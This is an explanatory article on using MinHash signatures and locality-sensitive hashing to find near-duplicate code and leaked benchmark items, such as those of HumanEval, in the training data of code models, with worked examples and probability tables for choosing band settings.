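# MinHash near-duplicate detection as a check for leaked test items in code-model training data

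## Leaked test items and copied code

MinHash estimates how much wording two texts share without comparing them word by word. Combined with locality-sensitive hashing, which puts similar texts in the same bucket, it can find near-duplicates (texts that share most of their wording but aren't identical) among hundreds of millions of files. People who assemble training data for code models routinely use the two methods to remove repeated files. Some researchers have also used them to check whether the questions on a programming test were already in a model's training data.

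Contamination, or leakage, is the presence in a model's training data of items, or copies of items, from a test later used to score the model. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) starts from the simplest definition, a training set and a test set that share at least one element, which read literally covers only identical items. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 83 software-engineering tests, also counts training items that are equivalent in meaning to a test item. Other researchers reserve the word for overlap that raises a score. Presence is the more workable meaning for anyone searching a corpus, because a search can establish that a copy is there but not how it affected the model.

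### Training on public code, scoring on public tests

A language model for code learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of files. Most of those files come from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers host their projects. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the training data for Codex, a 2021 model whose descendants powered GitHub's Copilot assistant. The data consisted of Python files gathered from 54 million repositories, with 159 GB left after filtering. That is too much for people to read, so whatever the repositories contain goes into training unless a filter catches it.

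To see how good the resulting model is, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. One task, or item, usually consists of a problem statement, a reference solution and some tests, meaning short pieces of code that run a program and check its output. The model gets the statement and writes a program, and it scores if the program passes the tests. The benchmarks that matter most for MinHash audits are these:

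- HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, each a function header with a short description, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) is a larger set of beginner-level tasks, most of them stated in a sentence.
- APPS has 10,000 problems, half for training and half for testing, and most of the test problems call for a whole program that reads input and prints an answer.
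- CodeForces problem sets are collections that researchers have drawn from the archive of Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests.
- LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent contest problems, so that a tester can score a model only on problems newer than its training data.
- QuixBugs consists of small classic algorithms in Python and Java, each with a one-line bug for the model to repair.
- SWE-bench takes real issue reports from open-source Python projects and asks for a change to the project's code that resolves the issue.

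Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because they expected leakage from GitHub, which already held solutions to problems from many sources. They knew of more than ten public repositories with solutions to Codeforces problems that make up part of APPS. They then released HumanEval on GitHub, so writing the problems by hand protected Codex, whose training data was collected in May 2020, but not models trained on later crawls of the site.

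Writing a problem by hand does not make it new, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. One HumanEval item asks for a function that adds 1 to every element of a list. The solution is a single line, and many programmers must have written it without ever hearing of HumanEval. If that line turns up in a training corpus, the match is real but is very weak evidence that anyone copied the benchmark.

Copied items can raise a model's score above its rate on unseen problems. Suppose 20 of HumanEval's 164 items are in the training data, and the model solves all 20 because it has seen the answers. If it solves half of the other 144, its score is (20 + 72) / 164, or 56%, while its rate on unseen problems is 50%. Someone who sees only the 56% can't work out the 50% without knowing which items leaked. Even a complete list of leaked items doesn't show how much of the score is recall, because the model might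 have solved some of the 20 without having seen them. Zhou and colleagues add that leakage also distorts comparisons with older program-analysis tools, which don't learn from training data.

A test item's problem statement, solution and tests can leak separately. A forum post may repeat a statement with no answer, and a student's repository may contain many solutions without their statements. A copied project may include the tests, which reveal the expected outputs. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between training data that contains only the input text and training data that also contains the answer. The second case is more serious for a programming test. A statement can also include working code. One HumanEval statement contains a complete function that encodes a string and asks the model for the function that decodes it. An auditor has to choose which part to search for, and a search for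 solutions won't find a leaked statement.

### Why public code is full of copies

Copying makes leakage a bigger problem because the same code often appears in many places. GitHub users can duplicate an entire project with one click, which is called forking, or download a project and upload it under a new name. *A Dataset for GitHub Repository Deduplication* (Spinellis, Kotti and Mockus, 2020) lists 10.6 million GitHub projects that are copies of others.

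Forks are the easy part, because GitHub labels them. Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017), in *DéjàVu*, left them out and looked at what remained: 4.5 million projects with 428 million files in four languages. Only 85 million of the files were distinct. (Their abstract puts the share of copies at 70%, but the counts give about 80%.) They compared files at three levels. A hash of the whole file catches exact copies. A hash of the file's tokens, the words and numbers left after stripping comments and spacing, catches copies that differ only in those. A clone detector called SourcererCC then looked for files with 80% of their tokens in common. Máj (2023), in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, a doctoral thesis by one of the study's authors, reprints the counts by language:

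| Language | Files | Distinct files | Distinct files with no near-duplicate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java | 72.9 million | 60% | 30% |
| C/C++ | 61.6 million | 27% | 13% |
| Python | 31.6 million | 29% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 million | 6% | 3% |

(Both percentages are shares of all files in the language.)

These figures describe GitHub almost a decade ago. Much of the duplication in the JavaScript row came from programmers committing the folder into which the language's package manager downloads other people's libraries. Only 6% of JavaScript projects included this folder, but it held almost 70% of the JavaScript files. Máj reports that 89% of the files outside it were also duplicates. The rest of the copying came from libraries pasted into a project's own source (called vendoring), tools that generate the same starter files for everyone, and coursework. In one case, several dozen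 students had each uploaded an instructor's homework template unchanged.

Coursework and interview practice matter more for benchmarks than one would expect from the raw file counts. Copied libraries are unlikely to contain test items, but a folder of someone's answers to LeetCode, a site of practice problems for job interviews, may well contain one because benchmark builders draw on the same site. Zhou and colleagues name this as one cause of the high leakage they found in some benchmarks.

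Benchmark items are often single functions, and file counts also understate how often functions are copied. Popescu (2025), in *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, cites a study of more than 23,000 Java projects by Golubev and Bryksin, who found that only 35.4% of methods (functions belonging to a class) had no clone elsewhere. Methods were copied much more often than whole files.

Duplicated code was measurably distorting test scores well before large language models. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018; presented at a conference in 2019) examined ten collections that researchers were using to train and test models of code. Their builders had already taken steps to remove exact copies, but near-duplicates still made up between 4.7% and 68.7% of each collection. Researchers usually split a collection at random into training and test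 files, so a test file often had a near-duplicate in the training set.

Allamanis then trained a small neural network to predict the next token in JavaScript files and scored it with and without the test files that had such a duplicate. Accuracy was 55.1% with them and 49.1% without. On identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables and functions, the duplicates doubled accuracy from 8.6% to 17.7%. A tool that guesses variable names scored 55.0% with duplicates and 34.4% without. Versions of the network with more capacity gained more from the duplicates, which Allamanis attributes to memorization. These models are now old and the exact numbers won't carry over, but the effect of capacity is worrying because models have since become much larger.

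### Four kinds of copy

Software engineers have studied copied code since the early 1990s, under the name of code clones, and they sort clones into four types. Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, give the standard definitions. A five-line Python function that adds up the positive numbers in a list will do to illustrate them:

```python
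def sum_positive(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total += max(v, 0)
    return total
```

A type 1 clone differs only in layout and comments:

```python
def sum_positive( values ):
  # ignore anything below zero
  total=0

  for v in values:
    total+=max(v,0)
  return total
```

A type 2 clone may also differ in names and constants:

```python
def add_gains(prices):
    result = 0.0
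    for p in prices:
        result += max(p, 0.0)
    return result
```

In a type 3 clone, someone has also added, removed or changed statements:

```python
def sum_positive(values):
    if not values:
        return 0
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > 0:
            total += v
    return total
```

A type 4 clone does the same job with different code:

```python
def sum_positive(values):
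    return sum(v for v in values if v > 0)
```

The first two types have precise definitions. A detector can strip the comments and spacing, replace every name with one placeholder and every constant with another, and check whether the results are identical. Type 2 clones have the same structure, but they don't necessarily do the same thing. Because `max` counts as a name, changing it to `min` in the original gives another type 2 clone, and that function adds up the negative numbers.

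Researchers don't agree on the limits of Type 3 and Type 4 clones. They differ on how many statements can change before a copy no longer counts as a clone, and on whether two different sorting algorithms are clones because both of them sort. Detectors can also give different results for the same pair of functions. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts SourcererCC, which measures the overlap between two fragments' tokens, with DECKARD, which compares their syntax trees.

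For leakage, the types also differ in what they suggest about where the code came from. A long type 1 match almost certainly means that one text descends from the other, or both from a common source. Type 4 clones arise all the time with no copying whatever, whenever two people solve the same exercise. (A training item that sets or solves the same task as a benchmark item in different words or code is called a semantic duplicate, and whether to count it as leakage is a dispute of its own.)

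Popescu matches the clone types to the terms dataset builders use. Exact duplicates correspond roughly to type 1, near-duplicates to type 2 and some of type 3, and semantic duplicates to type 4. The match is imperfect. For example, hashing the raw file, the most common test for exact duplicates, misses the type 1 clone above because of a comment and a few spaces. Allamanis excluded files with fewer than twenty identifier tokens from the analysis. `sum_positive` has nine, counting repeats, so a file containing only this function would not have appeared in those duplication figures, however many times people had copied it.

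### Deduplication and decontamination

Dataset builders compare texts for two purposes that are easy to confuse. Deduplication removes repeated material within a training corpus, while decontamination removes any material in the corpus that matches a benchmark. Popescu distinguishes duplication within one dataset from duplication across two, and the second kind causes contamination.

The same software can deduplicate a corpus and decontaminate it, but deduplication alone leaves leaked test items in place. When a deduplication program finds forty copies of a file, it normally keeps one. If the file is a solution to a HumanEval problem, the item still counts as leaked by the definition above, though the model trains on it less often, which probably weakens the memory. Decontamination has to remove all forty copies, and it can't begin until someone supplies the benchmark to compare against.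 A corpus that its builders cleaned against HumanEval in 2023 may still contain many items from a benchmark they didn't check.

An audit makes the same comparison as decontamination, but usually after the model has been trained, when it's too late to remove anything from the corpus. Zhou and colleagues instead deleted the leaked items they found from the benchmarks. That only works for leaks an auditor has found, and missed matches do more harm here than in deduplication. A deduplication run that misses one pair in ten still shrinks the corpus about as much as its builders wanted. If decontamination misses one leaked item in ten, those items stay in the training data, and people who read the benchmark score will assume the model had never seen them.

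## From a source file to a MinHash signature

MinHash came out of web search. Soon after engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation built the AltaVista search engine in 1995, a colleague complained to the computer scientist Andrei Broder that half of the first page of results was often variants of one document. In *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents*, Broder (2000) recalls objecting that fingerprints couldn't help, because they are designed to differ even when two documents are almost identical.

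The solution was to replace each document's single fingerprint with a short list of numbers, chosen so that similar documents share many of them. *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (Broder, 1997) set out the mathematics. An early run on 30 million web pages sorted 12.3 million into groups of identical or similar pages.

The same procedure works on source code. A program splits each file into tokens, collects every run of n consecutive tokens, turns each run into a number, and applies k hash functions to each number. For each function, it keeps the smallest result. These k results, one per function, are the file's MinHash signature.

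### Tokens and shingles

Broder assumes a parser that reduces a document to a "canonical" sequence of tokens, so that documents that differ only in ways the user has chosen to ignore give the same sequence. The tokens can be letters, words or lines. For code, a simple choice is to treat every unbroken run of letters, digits and underscores as a token and discard everything else, including spaces, brackets and operators.

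Take a short function that computes an average:

```python
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

Under that rule it becomes ten tokens: `def mean xs total sum xs return total len xs`. Someone copies the function and changes the last line so that an empty list no longer causes a division by zero:

```python
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / max(len(xs), 1)
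```

The copy has twelve tokens: `def mean xs total sum xs return total max len xs 1`.

Anything the tokenizer drops can't affect later steps. People usually want to drop layout, and many tools also strip comments before tokenizing. Dropping operators is riskier. If the copy had `*` where the original has `/`, it would compute something different but produce the same tokens. Where the bug in a QuixBugs item is a wrong operator, the broken and repaired programs produce the same tokens, so a match wouldn't show whether the repaired program had leaked or only the broken one.

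A shingle, or n-gram, is a run of n consecutive tokens. With n = 3, the first shingle of both functions is `def mean xs`, the second is `mean xs total`, and each later shingle starts one token further along. A text of t tokens has t − n + 1 shingles, so the original has eight and the copy has ten. From here on, the program treats each function as the set of its shingles.

### Jaccard similarity

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of elements they share divided by the number found in either:

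J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity runs from 0, for sets with nothing in common, to 1, for identical sets. Broder (1997) calls it resemblance and also defines containment, for the case where one text sits inside a longer one. The two versions of `mean` share six shingles. The original has two others and the copy has four others, for a total of twelve, so J = 6/12 = 0.5.

Computing J exactly requires both full sets, which are large. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives the example of a 50,000-byte document whose shingles take up about 200,000 bytes, even with each one shortened to a four-byte number. A signature of 1,000 bytes is usually enough to estimate J to within a few percent.

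### A signature worked by hand

A program first runs each shingle through an ordinary hash function, which turns a string into a number of fixed size. Two different shingles occasionally get the same number, but this hardly matters. If two unrelated files have 1,000 shingles each and the numbers are 32 bits long, the chance of any such collision is about 1 in 2,000. Broder used 64-bit numbers for AltaVista.

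Repeating this string hash hundreds of times would be slow. Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024), in *DafnyBench*, describe a widely shared script that avoids this. They used it to cut about 15,000 files in Dafny, a language for programs with machine-checked proofs, to about 5,000. The script hashes each shingle once, to a number x, and computes each further hash as (ax + b) mod p. Here p is a fixed prime, and a and b are random numbers drawn separately for each of the k functions. Every file has to go through the same k functions, or the signatures can't be compared.

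For a hand calculation it's enough to number the twelve shingles from 1 to 12 and use p = 13. The last six columns of this table are six hash functions, all taken mod 13:

| x | Shingle | Found in | 2x+3 | 5x+4 | 7x+2 | 3x+1 | 6x+7 | 9x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `def mean xs` | both | 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | `mean xs total` | both | 7 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
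| 3 | `xs total sum` | both | 9 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | `total sum xs` | both | 11 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | `sum xs return` | both | 0 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| 6 | `xs return total` | both | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | `return total len` | original | 4 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 8 | `total len xs` | original | 6 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 | `return total max` | copy | 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
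| 10 | `total max len` | copy | 10 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 11 | `max len xs` | copy | 12 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | `len xs 1` | copy | 1 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 4 |

The original's signature is the smallest value in each column among rows 1 to 8, which gives (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1). The copy's signature, taken the same way from rows 1 to 6 and 9 to 12, is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1). The two agree in the first, fourth, fifth and sixth positions. The estimate of J is the share of positions that agree, which is 4/6 or about 0.67. The true value is 0.5.

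That is a poor estimate, as expected with only six hashes. A real program uses a few hundred hash functions. It can read through a file's shingles once, without building a table, and lower each of the k running minimums whenever the corresponding function gives a smaller value.

### Why the share of equal minimums estimates J

If a hash function puts all possible shingles in a random order, with no ties, then each of the |A ∪ B| shingles that occur in A or B or both is equally likely to have the smallest hash value among them.

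If the smallest shingle in A ∪ B is in both sets, it is the minimum of both, so the two minimums are equal. If it is in only one set, the other set's minimum is larger, and the two differ. The minimums are therefore equal exactly when the smallest shingle belongs to A ∩ B, which happens with probability J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Broder's 2000 paper gives the proof in this form.

In the table, the two signatures disagree only under 5x+4 and 7x+2. Under 5x+4, the smallest value belongs to shingle 7, which only the original has, and under 7x+2 it belongs to shingle 9, which only the copy has. In each of the other four columns, the smallest value belongs to a shingle that both functions contain.

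The proof needs every shingle in a set to have the same chance of getting the smallest hash value. Broder, Charikar and colleagues, in *Min-Wise Independent Permutations*, call this property min-wise independence and show that it is impractical to get exactly. By their lower bound, a collection of orderings of 64-bit numbers with this property would be so large that recording which ordering a program had picked would take about 3 million terabytes. The formula (ax + b) mod p needs only two stored numbers, but it doesn't quite have the property. For example, 0 gets the smallest hash value in the set of whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 about twice as often as it should.

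Broder and colleagues still judged such functions good enough for practical use, because they do much better on randomly chosen sets than on runs of consecutive numbers. The string hash at the start scatters a file's shingles, so the sets that arise in practice should look more like random ones. (The hand example skipped that hash and numbered its shingles in order, which is just the kind of set these functions handle badly.)

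### The standard error

Score each hash function 1 if the two minimums are equal and 0 if they aren't. The score is 1 with probability J, so its average is J. Its variance is J − J², or J(1 − J), because squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged. The estimate is the average of k such scores. If the hash functions are independent, the variance of that average is J(1 − J)/k, and its standard error is the square root:

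SE = √( J(1 − J) / k )

For k = 255 and J = 0.7, the standard error is √(0.21/255), or about 0.029. About two-thirds of estimates will fall between 0.67 and 0.73, and 95% between 0.64 and 0.76. For the hand example, with k = 6 and J = 0.5, the standard error is 0.20, so an estimate of 0.67 is not unusual.

The formula doesn't include the number of shingles, so a signature of a given length is as accurate for two files of 50,000 shingles as for two files of 50. The error varies inversely with the square root of k, so halving it takes four times as many hash functions. Broder thought 100 samples were reasonable and 200 more than enough. He calculated that, across the whole web of 1997, there was less than a 0.1% chance that any pair with J below 0.5 would get an estimate above 0.9.

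Large errors are very rare, but small ones matter near a cut-off. Suppose an auditor uses 255 hashes and flags every pair with an estimate of at least 0.7. A pair with a true J of 0.65 has about a 1 in 20 chance of being flagged, and a pair at exactly 0.7 has about an even chance of being missed. An auditor who still has the files can compute J exactly for pairs near the cut-off. More hashes would also bring the estimate closer to J, but they wouldn't help if J is itself a bad measure of whether someone copied a test item.

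Broder's 1997 paper also describes a version that needs only one hash function and keeps the s smallest values from each file, instead of one value from each of many functions. To compare two files, a program merges their lists, takes the s smallest values from the result, and counts how many of those appear in both original lists. This takes less computation, but the later paper goes back to separate functions because the fast search for similar pairs depends on comparing signatures position by position.

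The best-known alternative to MinHash is SimHash, which Charikar introduced in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*. Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007) found it suitable for a collection of several billion web pages at Google. SimHash reduces a file to one short string of bits, and two files count as near-duplicates if their strings differ in only a few places. The number of differing bits depends on the angle between the two files' lists of weighted features, such as word counts, so unlike plain MinHash, SimHash can account for how often a word occurs.

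### What the set leaves out

A set records whether a shingle occurs but not how many times. Broder's example is the phrase "a rose is a rose is a rose", which has five four-word shingles but only three different ones. In code, a table of ten zeros and a table of ten thousand zeros both reduce to the single shingle `0 0 0`, so two files that differ only in the length of that table can have J = 1. Broder describes a variant that keeps the counts by numbering each repeat of a shingle, but found the plain set faster in practice.

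A set of shingles also records the order of tokens only within each run of n. The sequences a, c, a, b, a and a, b, a, c, a have exactly the same two-token shingles. In code, moving whole functions around in a file usually changes the set very little. If a file consists of two 100-token functions and someone swaps them, the only five-token shingles that change are the four that straddle the join. If no shingle repeats, the two versions share 192 of 200 distinct shingles, so J is 0.96. An auditor would want this high score, because a test item has leaked wherever it appears in the file.

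The choice of n sets how much order survives, and it can change J a great deal. These are the two versions of `mean` again:

| n | Shingles in original | Shingles in copy | Shared | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

J falls as n grows because changing one token affects every shingle that contains it, up to n of them. A Jaccard similarity of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing n and the tokenizer. A cut-off of 0.7 would flag this pair as near-duplicates with n = 1 but not with n = 2.

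A small n, by contrast, makes unrelated files look alike. *Finding Similar Items* recommends a value large enough that any given shingle is unlikely to appear in any given document. Its shingles are runs of characters, and it suggests 5 for emails and 9 for longer texts such as research articles. No equally simple rule exists for code tokens, but most Python files share `def`, `return`, `if`, `for` and `in` at n = 1, and many contain `for i in` even at n = 3.

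Some builders of code datasets still use single tokens. In *Code2Doc*, a collection of 13,358 functions with their documentation, Karaman and Akarsu (2025) strip comments, lowercase the code and compare functions as sets of individual words. Two functions with the same vocabulary then have J = 1 regardless of word order. This may be acceptable for deduplication, where a false match removes one function out of thousands, but in an audit the same match would count as a leaked test item.

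A large n can also leave a short function with no shingles. The HumanEval problem that adds 1 to every element of a list can be solved with a line like `return [x + 1 for x in l]`, which has seven tokens. That gives three shingles at n = 5 and none at n = 8, so an audit that searches for this line by itself with eight-token shingles can't find it, however many copies are in the corpus.

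## Finding similar files without comparing every pair

Signatures make two files quick to compare, but a large corpus has too many pairs to compare them all. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of public GitHub code that still had 1.05 billion Python files after cleaning, or about 5.6 × 10^17 pairs. A machine comparing a billion pairs of signatures per second would need more than 17 years.

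Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids almost all of this work by looking for exact matches between parts of signatures. A program can find exact matches without comparing pairs by storing each file under a key, so that files with the same key end up in the same place. Near-duplicates rarely have identical signatures, but they are likely to agree on some stretch of values, so LSH uses these stretches as keys.

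### Bands and buckets

The program splits each signature into b bands of r values and hashes each band to a single number. Every band position has its own table, and files with the same number in the same table form a bucket. Two files that share at least one bucket are a candidate pair.

In the hand calculation, the two versions of `mean` had the signatures (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1). With three bands of two values, they look like this:

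| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Copy | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The original and the copy agree in band 3, so they are a candidate pair. The original's band 1 also equals the copy's band 2, but this match doesn't count because those values come from different hash functions.

Write s for the Jaccard similarity of two files. Any one position in their signatures agrees with probability s, so all r values in a band agree with probability s^r. The band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r. If the hash functions are independent, all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability that at least one band matches is therefore

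P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For the two versions of `mean`, s = 0.5, r = 2 and b = 3, so P = 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. *PUFFER* (2026), which describes a deduplication system for collections that keep growing, traces the analysis to work by Indyk and Motwani in 1998 and Gionis and colleagues in 1999.

Longer bands are harder to match, while more bands give a pair more chances. The result is an S-shaped curve. P stays near zero for dissimilar files, climbs over a fairly narrow range and levels off near one. A common rule of thumb for where it climbs is

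s* = (1/b)^(1/r)

A pair with similarity s* has a (s*)^r = 1/b chance of matching in each band, so it matches in one band on average. Its chance of matching in at least one band is 1 − (1 − 1/b)^b, or about 64% for 16 or 17 bands. The cut-off at s*, which people call the threshold, is therefore gradual, and more than a third of the pairs exactly at s* never become candidates.

Tu and colleagues use five-token shingles and signatures of 255 values, split into 17 bands of 15. This gives a similarity threshold of (1/17)^(1/15), or about 0.83. At a similarity of 0.7, a given band matches with probability 0.7^15, or about 0.0047, so a pair has only an 8% chance of matching in at least one band and becoming a candidate. That chance rises to 79% at 0.85 and 98% at 0.9. Many builders of code datasets count files as near-duplicates at a similarity of 0.7 or higher, and this setting would miss most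 pairs at the lower end of that range.

### Requiring more than one shared band

For many languages, Tu and colleagues don't accept a pair on the strength of one shared band. They require one for Go, R and Rust, two for Java, C++ and shell scripts, and three for Python, JavaScript, C#, PHP and Ruby. (Strictly, the rule depends on the file extension.)

With p = s^r for the chance that a single band matches, the chance of at least m matches is

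P(at least m) = 1 − Σ C(b, i) p^i (1 − p)^(b − i), summed over i from 0 to m − 1

where C(b, i) is the number of ways to choose i bands out of b. For 17 bands of 15 values, this gives:

| Similarity | At least 1 band | At least 2 bands | At least 3 bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 8% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.85 | 79% | 44% | 18% |
| 0.90 | 98% | 89% | 71% |
| 0.95 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

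The similarity at which a pair has an even chance of being linked rises from 0.81 to 0.86 and then to 0.88. For a pair with a similarity of 0.85, this lowers the chance of being linked from about four in five to less than one in five. The strictest rule applies to Python, the language used in most well-known code benchmarks.

The strict rule does little harm to deduplication, because popular files have many copies and the program can link two copies through a third. Tu and colleagues' program removed 45% of the Python files. Since it keeps at least half of every group it finds, at least 91% of the files must have been in a group. A leaked test item may have only one altered copy in the corpus, with no third file to link the two.

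### Settings that miss fewer copies

Shorter bands raise recall. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web text, uses only 64 values, in 16 bands of four. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), on combining web collections in several languages, has 14 bands of eight. At the other extreme, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used 9,000 values, in 450 bands of 20. The formula gives these candidate probabilities, with one shared band enough in every case:

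| Bands × values | Threshold | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 × 4 | 0.50 | 64% | 98.8% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 14 × 8 | 0.72 | 5% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 450 × 20 | 0.74 | 0.04% | 30% | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| 17 × 15 | 0.83 | 0.05% | 8% | 46% | 98% |

(*SomaliWeb v1* prints 63.2% at 0.5 and 98.4% at 0.8 for its own setting. Both are a little too low.)

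The shortest signature in the table finds the most copies. More values make the similarity estimate more accurate, as the standard error formula shows, but recall depends on how the program divides them. With 9,000 values, the curve is steeper, rising from 30% to 99.5% as similarity increases from 0.7 to 0.8.

The 16 × 4 setting finds almost every pair with a similarity of 0.7, but it also lets in many unwanted pairs. Almost two-thirds of pairs at 0.5 become candidates, as do about one in eight at 0.3. A program that uses such a setting needs a way to discard them.

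### Checking the candidates

LSH can produce false positives, which are candidate pairs whose similarity is below the user's threshold, and false negatives, which are pairs above the threshold that never share a bucket. To remove false positives, the program checks each candidate pair again, either by computing the exact Jaccard similarity from the shingles, as in *SomaliWeb v1*, or by estimating it from the full signatures, as in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*. Both keep only pairs with a similarity of around 0.8 or higher.

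The check can't recover false negatives, because it runs only on pairs that match in at least one band. To interpret a report that an audit "used MinHash with a Jaccard threshold of 0.7", readers therefore also need the number of bands (b) and the number of rows per band (r). If the 0.7 refers to the check, and there are 17 bands of 15 rows, then 92% of the pairs at exactly 0.7 are never checked.

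Dataset builders often skip the check. Chenghao Mou, whose script Loughridge and colleagues used on their Dafny files, explains why in *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (2023). BigCode, an open collaboration on code models, built a large public code dataset called The Stack. At first, the team compared files as sets of single words, which produced so many false positives that checking was necessary. Switching to five-token shingles reduced the false positives considerably. The team then found that treating every candidate as a duplicate was faster and gave the best results for models trained on The Stack. Mou writes that they could tolerate losing a few files by mistake.

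Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released *The Stack v3*, the latest version of the dataset, in 2026. It covers 224 million GitHub repositories, and the team restored the check, accepting a candidate pair only if its similarity was at least 0.7. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the team discovered while building it that a bug had made version 2 discard more files than intended.

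Hugging Face says the new procedure has no false positives, which is slightly too strong. The check estimates similarity from 256 hash values, so some pairs a little below the cut-off will still pass.

Programs usually treat accepted pairs as links and put all connected files in one group, so a group can contain files that aren't similar to each other. Suppose file B has 100 distinct shingles, A consists of the first 70 and C of the last 70. A and B have a similarity of 0.7, as do B and C, but A and C share only 40 of 100 shingles, a similarity of 0.4. A chain of six such links can connect two files that have no shingles in common.

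The post *why legacy bucket unionization breaks lsh minhash dedup*, from the open language model developer LLM360, argues that, for this reason, deduplication programs should stop merging overlapping buckets. It proposes keeping the largest possible set of documents in which no two share a bucket. An auditor can use a simpler remedy and directly compare a file with any test item in its group before calling the file a leak.

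### Looking up a test item

Deduplication is an all-pairs search, since any file might duplicate any other. An audit is usually a query search, in which the auditor checks whether the corpus contains a near-duplicate of each item in a short list of benchmark items.

The program computes a signature for each test item, using the same tokenizer, shingle length and hash functions as for the corpus. It then cuts the signature into bands and looks up each band in the corresponding table. With 17 bands, HumanEval's 164 items require 2,788 lookups, however large the corpus is.

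*PUFFER* uses lookups of this kind to check new documents against a stored collection. For each band, the system keeps a sorted list of the distinct 64-bit keys seen so far. Two bands with different contents can get the same key by accident, but with a billion distinct keys per band and 16 bands, the chance of this is less than one in a billion for each document looked up.

*FOLD* (2026), another system for growing collections, replaces the buckets with a search through a graph of similar documents. It does this because finding and checking candidates takes more work as the stored corpus grows, a problem that a one-off audit of a fixed corpus doesn't have.

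An audit of a single benchmark may not need LSH. HumanEval's 164 items and Tu and colleagues' 1.05 billion Python files make about 170 billion pairs. A machine that would take 17 years to run the all-pairs search could compare these in about three minutes. Comparing every item with every file also avoids the false negatives that banding causes, though the similarity estimates can still be wrong.

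If the auditor does use LSH, a high-recall setting is practical because there are few queries. Suppose unrelated files have a similarity of 0.05. With 16 bands of four hashes each, about one unrelated pair in 10,000 becomes a candidate. For HumanEval, that means about 17 million candidates, which a program could check in 17 seconds at a million per second. An all-pairs search of the same corpus would produce 56 trillion candidates, which would take almost two years to check at the same rate.

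An auditor who reuses an existing deduplication index with 17 bands of 15 values has a 92% chance of missing a copy at similarity 0.7, and is almost certain to miss it if the program also requires three shared bands. If the original signatures still exist, a better option is to regroup the same 255 values into 63 bands of four, with three values left over. This doesn't require rereading the corpus, and it selects 98% of pairs at similarity 0.5 as candidates. If the builders kept only the band keys, the auditor has to start from the source files.

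The program can also index the benchmark instead of the corpus. HumanEval's 2,788 band keys take up about 22 kilobytes, so the index fits on any machine. The program computes a signature for each corpus file and looks up its band keys in the index. This suits a corpus too large to index, but each new benchmark requires another pass through the corpus, or at least through its saved signatures.

All these figures depend on the similarity between a whole item and a whole file, which is low when a short item sits inside a long file.

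### Memory and running time

Computing the signatures takes most of the time. text-dedup's *MinHash + LSH*, the documentation of Mou's software, gives the running time of this step as proportional to the number of documents times their length times the number of hash functions. LSH adds little to this, just one table entry per band for each document. Mou found that the total time grew almost in proportion to the size of the dataset. Removing near-duplicates from 1.4 TB took just under four hours on rented machines that cost $15 an hour, so the job cost less than $60.

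Very common files can slow this down. A bucket of 10,000 identical files contains about 50 million pairs, and a program that checks every pair has to compare them all. If the program accepts every candidate without checking, it can link all the other files in the bucket to a single file, which takes 9,999 links. The pseudocode that Loughridge and colleagues print for their Dafny files groups them this way, with no similarity check.

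Storage can be a bigger obstacle than time. A signature of 255 64-bit values takes 2,040 bytes, so the signatures of 1.05 billion Python files need about 2.1 TB. The index is smaller, at about 290 GB, because it stores only 17 entries per file, each with an 8-byte band key and an 8-byte file number. That is still more than most machines can hold in memory, and the collection includes other languages besides Python.

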